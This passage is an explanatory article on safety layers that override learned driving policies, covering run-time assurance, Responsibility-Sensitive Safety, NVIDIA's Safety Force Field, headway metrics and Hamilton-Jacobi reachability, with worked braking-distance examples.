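# Safety layers that override learned driving policies: how the safe set is defined and when it intervenes

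## What does a safety layer over a learned driver do?

A safety layer sits between a car's driving policy and its steering, throttle and brakes. The policy proposes what the car should do next. The layer checks whether the car could still avoid a crash after doing it and, if not, sends a different command. Control researchers call this a safety filter, and in aerospace it is usually called run-time assurance. A learned driving policy is a trained model that turns sensor data or a scene description into a planned path or a steering and speed command. Engineers want a safety layer for such a policy because they can design and check the layer without knowing how the model arrives at its output.

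### Origins

The idea is older than learned driving, and its best-documented success comes from military aviation. In autumn 2014, F-16 fighters began to carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It continually predicts the path the jet would take in one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a hard pull-up, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path comes within a buffer distance of the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot blacked out in a turn of nearly 9g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

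The unreliable controller in that story was a person, but the same wrapper also works for software, where it is called the Simplex architecture. A capable but unverified controller runs the machine while a monitor checks whether the machine is about to breach its safety limits. If it is, a switch passes control to a simpler, verified controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the wrapper gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they change that controller. This saves a lot of work when the main controller is a neural network that its developers retrain every few weeks.

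Automatic emergency braking brought a narrow kind of safety layer to ordinary cars in the 2000s. Sensors track the gap ahead, and the car brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. Robotics researchers meanwhile built more general versions under several names, often unaware of one another's work. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, showed that these methods share one structure, and the definitions below mostly follow theirs.

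### What the policy proposes, and how it goes wrong

Early learned drivers produced steering commands directly from a camera image. Most research systems now produce a trajectory, a short sequence of positions for the car to follow, which a conventional controller then tracks. One reason, given in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is that software can lay a trajectory over the map and check it for collisions and for leaving the drivable area. A steering or throttle command is harder to check because its effect depends on the car's speed and on how the vehicle responds. A safety layer can work with either, but it has to simulate the car's motion before it can check a command.

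These policies learn mainly by imitating recorded driving, which covers the situations that good drivers get into. If the policy drifts slightly from what the expert would have done, the car enters a situation that is rare in the training data, the policy's next output is worse, and the errors compound. Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, does not guarantee safety on its own either. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees of each family of methods and lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the vehicle.

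A learned driver can therefore perform well on average and still make errors that no human driver would make. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested this with 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one showed a familiar scene and the other changed one thing about it. The success rate of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data completed 95.3% of those routes, so the scenes were solvable.

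On a road completely blocked by parked vehicles, a model called TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in front of it but planned to drive on at full speed. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its combined score on blocked roads even though the simulator gives it the exact position of every object, so better sensing alone would not have prevented its failures. When the obstacle was a large wall, in most cases with a picture of a road printed on it, the scores of the four strongest models fell from nearly perfect to zero. The scenes were simulated and deliberately odd, so these rates do not carry over to real streets. But even a crude check of TransFuser++'s planned path against its own detections would have exposed the coming crash. The printed wall is harder to catch, because a safety layer that relies on the policy's own perception will miss whatever that perception misses.

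Plain errors occur on real roads too. Waymo, the robotaxi company, recalled almost 4,000 vehicles in June 2026 after some drove into closed freeway zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). At the end of November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the causes as entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. These are complete commercial systems, so the recalls are evidence about driving software in general more than about learned policies. They also show a limit of safety layers, since a layer that guards only against collisions would not stop a car from entering a closed lane that is empty.

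### Three parts

Hsu and colleagues divide every safety layer into a monitor, a fallback manoeuvre and a rule for changing the learned driver's proposed action. The monitor checks whether the proposal is safe. The fallback manoeuvre is always available to the car, and is typically braking to a stop in its lane. The rule determines which command reaches the actuators when the monitor finds the proposal unsafe.

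In the simplest design the rule is a switch. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write it in roughly this form, where $x$ is the current state, $\pi(x)$ the policy's proposal, $\pi_{\text{fb}}(x)$ the fallback command and $\Delta$ the safety margin that the monitor computes:

$$u = \begin{cases} \pi(x) & \text{if } \Delta(x, \pi(x)) > \Delta_{\min} \\ \pi_{\text{fb}}(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

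The monitor can get its margin by evaluating a function that engineers computed or trained beforehand, or by simulating the next few seconds as the car drives. A safety layer can also use a gentler rule than the switch, such as sending the safe command closest to the proposed one.

### The safe set

A monitor that tests whether the car is touching anything detects a collision too late for the safety layer to prevent it.

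A car travelling straight towards a wall at $v = 20$ m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it at $b = 6$ m/s², needs $v^2/2b = 400/12$, or 33.3 m, to stop. At 30 m from the wall, it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Even if it brakes fully from that point, it hits the wall at 6.3 m/s. To stop within 30 m, it would have to be travelling at less than about 19 m/s.

The definitions make this distinction exact. The state $x$ collects everything needed to predict what happens next, here the gap $d$ and the speed $v$. The failure set $F$ contains the states that count as failures, here those with $d < 0$. The car's motion follows $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where $u_k$ is the command in control cycle $k$ and $w_k$ stands for whatever the model cannot predict, such as a gust of wind or another driver's choice. A set of states $\Omega$ is controlled-invariant if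 some control rule $\pi$ can keep the car inside it indefinitely:

$$f(x, \pi(x), w) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega \text{ and every } w \text{ within the assumed bounds.}$$

A safe set is a controlled-invariant set that has no state in common with $F$. For the car and the wall, with braking as the only way out, the largest safe set consists of the states with

$$d - \frac{v^2}{2b} \ge 0.$$

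The left-hand side is the gap that would remain after a full stop. With a gap of 30 m and a speed of 20 m/s, it is −3.3 m. The car is then outside the safe set because a crash is inevitable, but it is not yet in the failure set because the crash has not happened.

A car has many possible safe sets, and some are too restrictive to be useful. The states in which the car stands still, clear of everything, form a safe set, but a layer that enforced it would never let the car move. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a merge onto a moderately busy highway that counted as safe. The least restrictive choice is the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which some control rule can avoid failure indefinitely. A layer that enforced this set would override only commands that would immediately take the car out of it. For most vehicles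 in traffic, nobody can compute the maximal safe set exactly, so a real layer enforces an approximation, called its safety envelope.

"Safe" here always means safe under stated assumptions. The definition above requires safety for every disturbance within the bounds. A weaker version requires only that the car avoid failure with probability at least $1-\delta$. Hsu and colleagues are wary of the weaker version for driving because even a small $\delta$ can leave out the rare events that matter most.

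### One control cycle

Suppose the same car is 36 m from the wall, still travelling at 20 m/s, with a safety layer that runs ten times a second. The policy has not detected the wall and outputs a command to hold speed. The monitor simulates one cycle of that command followed by full braking. After a tenth of a second the car would be 34 m from the wall and could still stop with 0.7 m to spare, so the layer passes the command through unchanged.

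In the next cycle the policy again proposes 20 m/s. In the simulation, the car starts braking 32 m from the wall and hits it at 4 m/s. The monitor therefore rejects the proposal, and the layer brakes from 34 m, where the previous cycle had already shown that braking works. Researchers call this scheme model predictive shielding. Because each cycle checks that the fallback will still work in the next, the layer keeps the car where the fallback works, provided it starts there and the model is accurate. These calculations assume that the brakes act instantly; a real layer would add a margin for the delay.

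Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare layers by their filter-inactive sets. If $\pi_{\text{sf}}(x)$ is the command that comes out of the layer, the filter-inactive set is

$$I = \{\, x \notin F : \pi_{\text{sf}}(x) = \pi(x) \,\},$$

the states in which the layer leaves the proposal alone. For a policy that holds 20 m/s regardless, $I$ covers every gap of at least 35.3 m, the stopping distance plus the 2 m that the car covers in one cycle. For a policy that itself brakes fully at 34 m, that state belongs to $I$ too. The set therefore describes a layer and a policy together, and a count of interventions says little about a layer until one knows which policy it was correcting.

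### Too late, or for nothing

A layer can intervene too late, or when the policy would have stayed safe without it. Late intervention usually results from a wrong assumption or measurement. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s². The car then needs 66.7 m to stop, but a layer that uses 6 m/s² in an otherwise correct calculation doesn't brake until the car is 34 m from the wall, and the car hits it at 14 m/s.

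Always assuming 3 m/s² avoids the first error but produces the second. On a dry road the layer would then brake about 33 m earlier than it had to, often when the driver was about to slow down anyway. Kim and colleagues single out a less obvious cause of needless interventions. Many layers check whether the fallback would work but not whether the policy's own plan is safe. If the policy is about to steer into an empty neighbouring lane, a layer whose only fallback is braking may brake hard even though the planned path is clear. A fallback that can swerve as well as stop reduces this problem.

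How to weigh missed interventions against needless ones depends on the machine. For a lift door, missing a person in the way is far worse than reopening for nobody. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. In 1995, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and recover when they felt they must, to find out how late an automatic recovery should begin. Under the resulting criterion, an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

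Passengers in a driverless car have no such switch, but false alarms still make driving less safe. Guan and colleagues warn that emergency braking that triggers too often raises the risk of rear-end collisions, and that an overly strict monitor can leave the car crawling or stuck. They ask researchers to publish trigger conditions and intervention frequency along with crash figures, which seems the minimum needed to judge a safety layer.

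### Fixed and learned envelopes

The wet road also shows why researchers disagree about where the envelope should come from. A fixed envelope is a formula, or the result of a computation on a stated model, with parameters that engineers choose in advance. The stopping-distance rule is one example, and Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules extend the same reasoning to traffic. Reachability analysis computes envelopes for cases that no short formula covers. Anyone can inspect the assumptions behind a fixed envelope, and its guarantee holds as long as they do. But it is hard to choose parameters that suit both a dry road and a wet one, or both a timid driver in the next lane and a reckless one.

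A learned envelope uses data to set its boundary or the assumptions behind it. A neural network might learn from simulated near-crashes to estimate the safety margin. A simpler layer might keep the braking formula but estimate the road's grip, or observe another driver for a few seconds and narrow the range of actions it allows for. Both approaches can fit the envelope more closely to the situation, so the layer intervenes less.

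Hsu and colleagues note that a layer relying on a neural network's estimate of the margin has no inherent guarantee. Statistical theory can provide a probabilistic guarantee, but only if situations on the road follow the same distribution as those in training. Gerstenecker and colleagues built their altered routes specifically to break that condition. Layers that adjust their assumptions to observed behaviour usually cannot guarantee safety for all time unless their designers make further assumptions about how people drive. One compromise is to learn the fallback manoeuvre but have the monitor use conventional simulation with stated error bounds. A badly trained fallback then fails the check more often and makes the layer more restrictive, but it cannot make an unsafe proposal pass.

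## How do braking rules define a fixed safety area?

A car approaching a wall must be able to stop before reaching it. A car following another has more room to stop, because the car ahead also travels some distance while braking. Mobileye, a maker of driving software and camera systems, based its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules on this calculation of stopping distances.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed the braking rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought test mileage could never prove a car safe. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, and the researchers wanted a machine a thousand times safer. Showing that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test after every change to the planning software. Proving that certain rules prevent crashes requires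 assumptions about how other people drive instead of test mileage.

### The following distance

Suppose the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower takes a moment to respond and, at worst, is still accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too. RSS counts the gap as safe if the follower still stops short of the leader. The calculation uses four parameters:

- $\rho$, the follower's response time
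- $a$, the most it may accelerate during that time
- $b_{\min}$, the least braking it will apply afterwards
- $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking it expects from the leader

A follower travelling at $v_r$ covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ before its brakes act. By then its speed is $v_r + a\rho$, so it needs another $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_{\min}$ to stop. The leader, travelling at $v_f$, stops after $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$. The gap has to cover the difference:

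$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

The plus sign turns a negative result into zero. The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions. This is enough as long as the follower's assumed braking is weaker than the leader's, because once the leader is slower, it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped.

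For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 12.75 m before it brakes, reaches 26 m/s and needs another 84.5 m to stop. The leader stops in 39.1 m, so the safe gap is 58.2 m. If the follower can brake at 6 m/s², the gap falls to 30.0 m.

| Assumption, with the others as in the first row | Safe gap at 25 m/s |
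|---|---|
| Response 0.5 s, acceleration 2, follower brakes at 4, leader at 8 m/s² | 58.2 m |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 30.0 m |
| Leader brakes at 10 m/s² | 66.0 m |
| Response time 1 s | 78.1 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 51.6 m |
| Leader stops instantly | 97.3 m |

The rows apply different engineering assumptions to the same traffic. Suppose a layer enforces the 30.0 m gap but the car's brakes manage only 4 m/s². In the worst case, the car hits the stopped leader at 15 m/s (54 km/h). If the car's brakes work as assumed but the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the car hits the leader at 9.7 m/s. Neither collision contradicts the theorem, because its conditions were not met.

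Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a follower cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake, so $b_{\max}$ has to be assumed. A high value covers more cars but forces everyone to keep further apart. In the extreme case, the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it were parked. They want regulators to choose the parameter values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which documents an open-source RSS library, describes its values as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

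### Beside and head-on

The lateral rule imagines that two neighbouring cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake their sideways movement. Each car's share of the distance has the same form as the follower's stopping distance above. For a car with speed $u$ and braking $b$ it is

$$D(u, b) = u\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(u + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the sideways speeds of the two cars, each counted as positive when that car moves towards the other. With sideways values for $a$ and $b$, the safe distance is

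$$d_{\min}^{\text{lat}} = \mu + \big[\, D(u_1, b_{\text{lat}}) + D(u_2, b_{\text{lat}}) \,\big]_+$$

RSS adds the margin $\mu$ because no car holds a perfectly steady line. With a response time of 0.5 s, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², two cars that keep to their lanes need a sideways gap of 6 cm plus $\mu$. If one drifts towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.31 m plus $\mu$. RSS measures sideways position relative to the lane, so a car that follows a bend does not count as swerving.

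When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, their stopping distances add up:

$$d_{\min} = D(v_1, b_{\text{correct}}) + D(|v_2|, b_{\min})$$

The speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$ and the acceleration $a$ are now measured along the road. Car 2 is on the wrong side, perhaps overtaking, and under RSS its driver is expected to brake harder than the driver in the correct lane. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, and car 2 brakes at 4 m/s² and car 1 at 3 m/s², they need a gap of 90.2 m.

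### When the response starts and ends

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthways and sideways, because cars in a queue are always too close sideways and cars side by side are always too close lengthways. A car must respond as soon as the second of these distances becomes too short, and that distance determines the response. A car that gets too close to the one ahead must brake, while a car that drifts too close to the one beside it must stop drifting but need not brake.

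For the next $\rho$ seconds, the follower may do anything except accelerate at more than $a$. After that it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off while the gap is too short. The leader only has to avoid braking harder than $b_{\max}$. Two oncoming cars must both brake to a stop. Mobileye calls these requirements the proper response.

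In a safety layer, the proper response limits what the learned driving policy may command. The layer calculates a limit on acceleration for each nearby car and applies the strictest. If another driver neglects their duty, RSS also requires the car to swerve or brake to avoid a collision when it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. The layer plans this manoeuvre as if the other driver will keep accelerating or braking at their current rate.

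### Why no crash follows, and when one does

The proof is by induction over time, starting from a moment when the gap is safe. A crash cannot happen before the gap becomes unsafe. At the instant the gap becomes unsafe, it equals $d_{\min}$, and from that distance the proper response avoids a crash by definition. That response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary follower. A stationary follower waits until the gap is safe before it sets off, and the argument repeats. The RSS envelope is therefore a controlled-invariant set whose fallback manoeuvre is the proper response.

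The induction treats one pair of cars at a time, which reduces computation but limits the duties that RSS can impose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a tailgated car to speed up a little, but rejected the rule because the same car might also have to brake for someone ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the rule for following another car is both safe and optimal. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive safely.

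The proof for car-following assumes that the lead car never reverses or brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. If the lead car hits a stationary lorry, it stops faster than any brakes could stop it, and the gap behind it may be too short. The proof for several lanes assumes that every driver responds properly. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway has no escape if another car steers into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the only way to rule this out is to stay in the parking lot. They promise only that the car will not cause a crash.

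Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, show that a car can follow RSS and still be in a crash. They trained an algorithm to find pedestrian movements and sensor errors that make a simulated car hit someone at a crossing. In most of the crashes that the standard search found, the car was not at fault under RSS. In one, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. The danger was sideways and the car was not moving sideways, so its response counted as proper throughout. When the researchers rewarded the search for improper responses, it found more useful failures, including one in which sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all.

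Others object to how RSS assigns blame, which matters more for deciding legal liability than for controlling the vehicle. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* that RSS holds a driver responsible for departing from the proper response without explicitly considering whether the departure caused the collision.

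Junctions and merges are difficult for a safety layer in practice because the proper responses to two cars on differently shaped routes can contradict each other. RSS adds priority rules for these places. Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) found RSS's description of merging too general to implement and wrote their own in *eRSS-RAMP*.

### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The chip maker NVIDIA presented a rival scheme in March 2019. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) derives it from the single principle that all road users should carry out a safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before it is too late. For a car, the procedure is to brake firmly to a stop while ending any sideways movement.

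The layer works out which stretch of road the car could occupy at each future moment if it started the procedure now. The stretch has two limits, because the car might brake only as hard as the procedure requires or as hard as is physically possible. The whole region in space and time is the car's claimed set. Two road users are in an unsafe state when their claimed sets overlap. The reference site Criticality Metrics gives the definition in essentially this form, where $C_i(x)$ is the claimed set of road user $i$ in the joint state $x$:

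$$U = \{\, x : C_1(x) \cap C_2(x) \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

The safety envelope is everything outside $U$. A car that carries out the procedure never enlarges its claimed set. If every car starts the procedure before the claimed sets touch, the sets never overlap and the cars never collide.

For one car behind another, this is very close to RSS. Two cars at 25 m/s, with braking of 4 and 8 m/s² as before, reach the boundary at a gap of 39.1 m, which is the RSS distance for a response time of zero. RSS adds another 19.1 m for the half-second delay. Nistér and colleagues leave that allowance to the manufacturer because they want a standard to govern observable behaviour, whatever the car's internal delay. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface*, the documentation for its driving software, describes a setting that makes the claimed sets grow over time to cover reaction time and uncertainty.

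The two schemes differ more when cars steer. RSS requires at least one of the two distances to be safe, whereas NVIDIA's method uses the whole region that each car might sweep through. Nistér and colleagues give the example of a car that edges diagonally into a congested lane at low speed. Neither its sideways nor its lengthways distance from the car behind is safe, so a scheme with separate distances forbids the move. NVIDIA's method allows it as long as the claimed sets do not overlap.

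NVIDIA also replaces the list of duties with a calculation. A function $\Phi$, the safety potential, measures how far two claimed sets overlap. It changes with the states $x_A$ and $x_B$ of both road users:

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_A}\cdot\dot{x}_A + \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_B}\cdot\dot{x}_B$$

Car A controls only the first term. The layer allows any steering and braking that keeps this term at least as low as the safety procedure would, and the procedure never makes the term positive. If both cars comply, $\Phi$ cannot rise. The ordinary duties follow from this without further rules. A follower has to brake, its leader may take any action, and a car whose neighbour cuts in may swerve away as well as brake.

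Right of way does not affect the calculation, so a car that has it must still brake for a cyclist who fails to yield. A separate layer handles the rules of the road. Nistér and colleagues also suggest running the whole check on three independent perception systems and permitting only what the majority permits. That would help with the printed wall in the Fail2Drive tests if at least two of the systems detected it.

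Within about a week of the announcement, Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) called NVIDIA's scheme a close replica of RSS with the terms renamed. The two are similar for cars in a queue but much less so for steering. NVIDIA's introduction cites an underlying paper that it dates to 2017, the year RSS appeared, so the dates alone don't settle which came first. Mobileye also complained that NVIDIA had left the safety procedure unspecified apart from one simple example. The software documentation now partly fills that gap by listing three ways to steer during the stop: freeze the steering angle (the default), continue straight, or line up with the road.

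### Time-to-collision and headway

Simpler thresholds are much older than either scheme. Time-to-collision, which dates from the 1960s, is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's own speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_r - v_f}, \qquad \text{THW} = \frac{d}{v_r}$$

A system with such a threshold warns or brakes when the number of seconds falls below a fixed value.

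Time-to-collision (TTC) assumes that both cars keep their current speeds. Two cars travelling 5 m apart at 25 m/s therefore have an infinite TTC, although moderate braking by the leader could cause a crash. *Integrating Naturalistic Insights in Objective Multi-Vehicle Safety Framework* (2024) warns that some measures can rate a tailgating car as safe. Töttel, Zipfl and colleagues (2021), in *Reliving the Dataset*, prefer the inverse, $1/\text{TTC}$, because it stays finite at equal speeds. However, the tailgating car's value is then zero, which still indicates no risk.

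Time headway flags the tailgater, whose headway is 0.2 s, but it ignores the leader's speed. At 25 m/s, a two-second headway is 50 m whether the car ahead is also moving at 25 m/s or is parked. Even if the following car brakes instantly at 6 m/s², it needs 52.1 m to stop. A two-second threshold would therefore accept a 50 m gap to a parked car, even though braking could no longer prevent a crash. When the two cars' speeds match, headway is a rough version of RSS, and the gaps of 58.2 m and 30.0 m correspond to headways of 2.3 and 1.2 seconds.

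Neither threshold depends on whether the car could still avoid a crash if the leader braked, so neither defines a safe set. The choice of measure also makes a large difference. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 measures for the US road safety regulator, using German motorway recordings and near-crashes staged on a test track. It scored how often pairs of measures agreed about which situations were riskier, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. The average was 0.650. Time-to-collision and a variant that differs slightly in how it predicts the follower's motion scored only 0.67. Safety layers that use different measures would probably often intervene at different moments.

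### Fitting the rules to recorded traffic

Several researchers have tried to estimate the RSS parameters from real driving. Elli (2021) used a search algorithm on drone recordings of American highway traffic to look for the response time, acceleration and two braking values that would bring the RSS distance as close as possible to the gaps drivers kept. Elli treated ordinary following separately from critical events, the 0.15% of cases in which a driver braked at 4 m/s² or harder.

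To validate the result on the complete dataset, Elli changed the response time from 1.92 s to 0.5 s. In the example with the follower braking at 4 m/s², that change alone reduces the safe gap from 116.6 m to 58.2 m. Lin and colleagues use 0.83 s, which they report as the average from road trials in California. That value would make the gap 71.2 m.

Huang, Elli and colleagues argue in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* that natural driving shows what people regard as safe and comfortable. Lin and colleagues mention two parameter studies on highD, a set of German motorway recordings, and say that one found values that allow thorough checks without holding up traffic.

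Such fits show how closely people follow each other, which is useful for a car sharing the road with them, but they are weaker evidence that the distance is sufficient. Singh and colleagues note that the highD recordings contain no collisions. The drivers could therefore have kept gaps that were too short for an emergency without the recordings showing it.

How often human drivers breach the RSS distance depends on the parameters. A driver who follows at 25 m/s with a headway of 1.5 s is 37.5 m behind the leader, which satisfies the 30.0 m rule but breaks the 58.2 m rule. The closest measurement is for a legal distance rather than RSS. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recorded gaps with Germany's safety-distance rule, represented as a three-second gap, and found that drivers bent the rule by around 10% on average. Three seconds at 25 m/s is 75 m, more than either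 RSS example requires. The result doesn't measure the share of drivers who would break RSS, but it suggests that a car that obeys a formal distance exactly will often leave more room than the drivers around it.

### Is the envelope too cautious?

Lin and colleagues make a common criticism of RSS, that it plans for the worst case and so can make driving too cautious. The driver at 37.5 m would break the 58.2 m rule for as long as traffic stayed dense. A safety layer in the same position would keep braking to open the gap, and other cars might keep moving into it.

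Mobileye replies that RSS is a deliberate compromise. *Vision Zero* (2019), its paper on extending RSS to cars with human drivers, says that the rules should permit agile driving because overly defensive driving would block traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contrast RSS with a stricter idea of care, under which a car could change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust their speed. RSS lets the car move into a smaller gap, on the assumption that the driver behind will respond reasonably. They also say that a computer responds faster and brakes better than most people, so the response and braking values used for a robotic car can give it a shorter safe distance.

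The reply is fair about the form of the rules, but the shorter distance depends on the braking figure. In the example, the distance is 28 m shorter, but if the layer is set for braking at 6 m/s² and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car crashes at 54 km/h.

Some of the caution is unnecessary. The formula assumes that the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout its response time, but a safety layer inside the car has access to the car's actual acceleration. Lin and colleagues describe RSS_X, a modified version by Hassanin and others that uses the car's latest acceleration instead and adds a small standstill gap. For a car that holds a steady speed, this reduces the required distance from 58.2 m to 51.6 m plus the standstill gap.

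Weather is harder to allow for because rain reduces how hard both the leader and the follower can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest separate values for wet roads, ice and snow. At 25 m/s, a layer that lowered the braking value for its own car to 3 m/s² but left the leader's at 8 m/s² would require a gap of 86.4 m. If both cars can brake at only 3 m/s², 21.3 m is enough. If the leader has better tyres and can brake at 4 m/s², the follower needs 47.3 m.

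## How is a safe set computed from a model of the car and its traffic?

A braking formula covers only the situation it was derived for. Once a car can swerve as well as brake, or has to pass several obstacles, usually no short formula describes the states from which it can still avoid a crash. Engineers can instead model how the car moves, how hard it can brake and steer, and what other road users might do, and have a computer calculate those states. One method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, works backwards from a crash to find every state that leads to it. Another, online verification, works forwards from the traffic around the car, a few seconds at a time.

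### Backwards from the crash

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the backward method with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The failure set contains the states in which they are closer than that. The computer finds all the earlier states from which one aircraft cannot avoid the failure set if the other flies in the worst possible way.

The calculation begins with a function $\ell(x)$, the signed distance to the failure set. It is positive outside the set, zero on its edge and negative inside. Predicting whether the car will crash then means calculating how low $\ell$ will fall.

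The computation treats driving as a game between the car and a disturbance, which stands for everything the car does not control. The state changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x, u, w)$, where $u$ is the car's command and $w$ is the disturbance. The car chooses $u$ to maximize the lowest future value of $\ell$, and the disturbance chooses $w$ to minimize it, both within stated limits. At each instant, $w$ may depend on the car's current command but not on later ones.

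*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that this advantage makes the result cautious. Bansal and colleagues explain that a guarantee has to cover every disturbance that could occur, including the one that happens to be worst for whatever the car does. The advantage does not mean that the other driver is hostile or can read the car's commands.

The outcome of the game is the safety value function,

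$$V(x,t) = \inf_{w}\, \sup_{u}\, \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} \ell(x(\tau)),$$

which gives the smallest margin that the car can secure between now, $t$, and the end of the period considered, $T$. Here $w$ ranges over the disturbance's permitted strategies. The states with $V < 0$ form the backward reachable tube. From any of them the disturbance can force a failure, however well the car drives. The remaining states are safe up to time $T$.

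To find $V$, the computer starts at $T$ and steps back in time. At $T$ there is no future left to consider, so the margin is simply $\ell(x)$. One short step $\Delta t$ earlier, the margin is either the current distance to failure or the best margin available after the step, whichever is smaller:

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\, \ell(x),\; \max_u \min_w V_{k+1}\big(x + f(x,u,w)\,\Delta t\big) \Big\}.$$

As the steps get shorter, this rule turns into a differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

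$$\min\Big\{\, \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w),\; \ell(x) - V \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \ell(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ describes how the margin changes with each part of the state. It also gives the best safe control, which is the command that does most to preserve the margin against the worst disturbance:

$$u^*(x) = \arg\max_u \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w).$$

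Borquez (2026) notes in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* that the tube typically stops growing once the period is long enough. $V$ then no longer depends on time, and the states with $V \ge 0$ form the maximal safe set. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) therefore calls $V$ the least conservative certificate available for the system.

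### Braking for a wall

The car heading for a wall is simple enough to solve by hand. Its state consists of the gap $d$ and the speed $v$, and $\ell$ is just $d$. The gap shrinks at the rate $v$, the car chooses an acceleration $u$ no lower than $-b$, and there is no disturbance. The converged value function is

$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Its gradient is $(1, -v/b)$, so the best the car can do is

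$$\max_u \nabla V \cdot f = \max_u \Big( -v - \frac{v}{b}\,u \Big).$$

The maximum is at $u = -b$, where the expression equals zero. The other term in the equation, $\ell - V$, equals $v^2/2b$, which is never negative, so the equation holds. The best safe control is full braking, and the boundary $V = 0$ is the stopping distance. For a speed of 20 m/s and braking of 6 m/s², this distance is 33.3 m, as before.

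The example also shows why the calculation has to extend far enough into the future. The car covers 28 m in the first two seconds of full braking from 20 m/s. A calculation that ended at two seconds would classify a gap of 30 m as safe, although the car would hit the wall moments later. The tube reaches its full size only after 3.3 seconds, when the car has come to rest.

### What the leader may do

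When the obstacle is a car ahead instead of a wall, the state consists of the gap and the two cars' speeds, and the disturbance is the lead car's acceleration. In the worst case, the lead car brakes as hard as the model permits.

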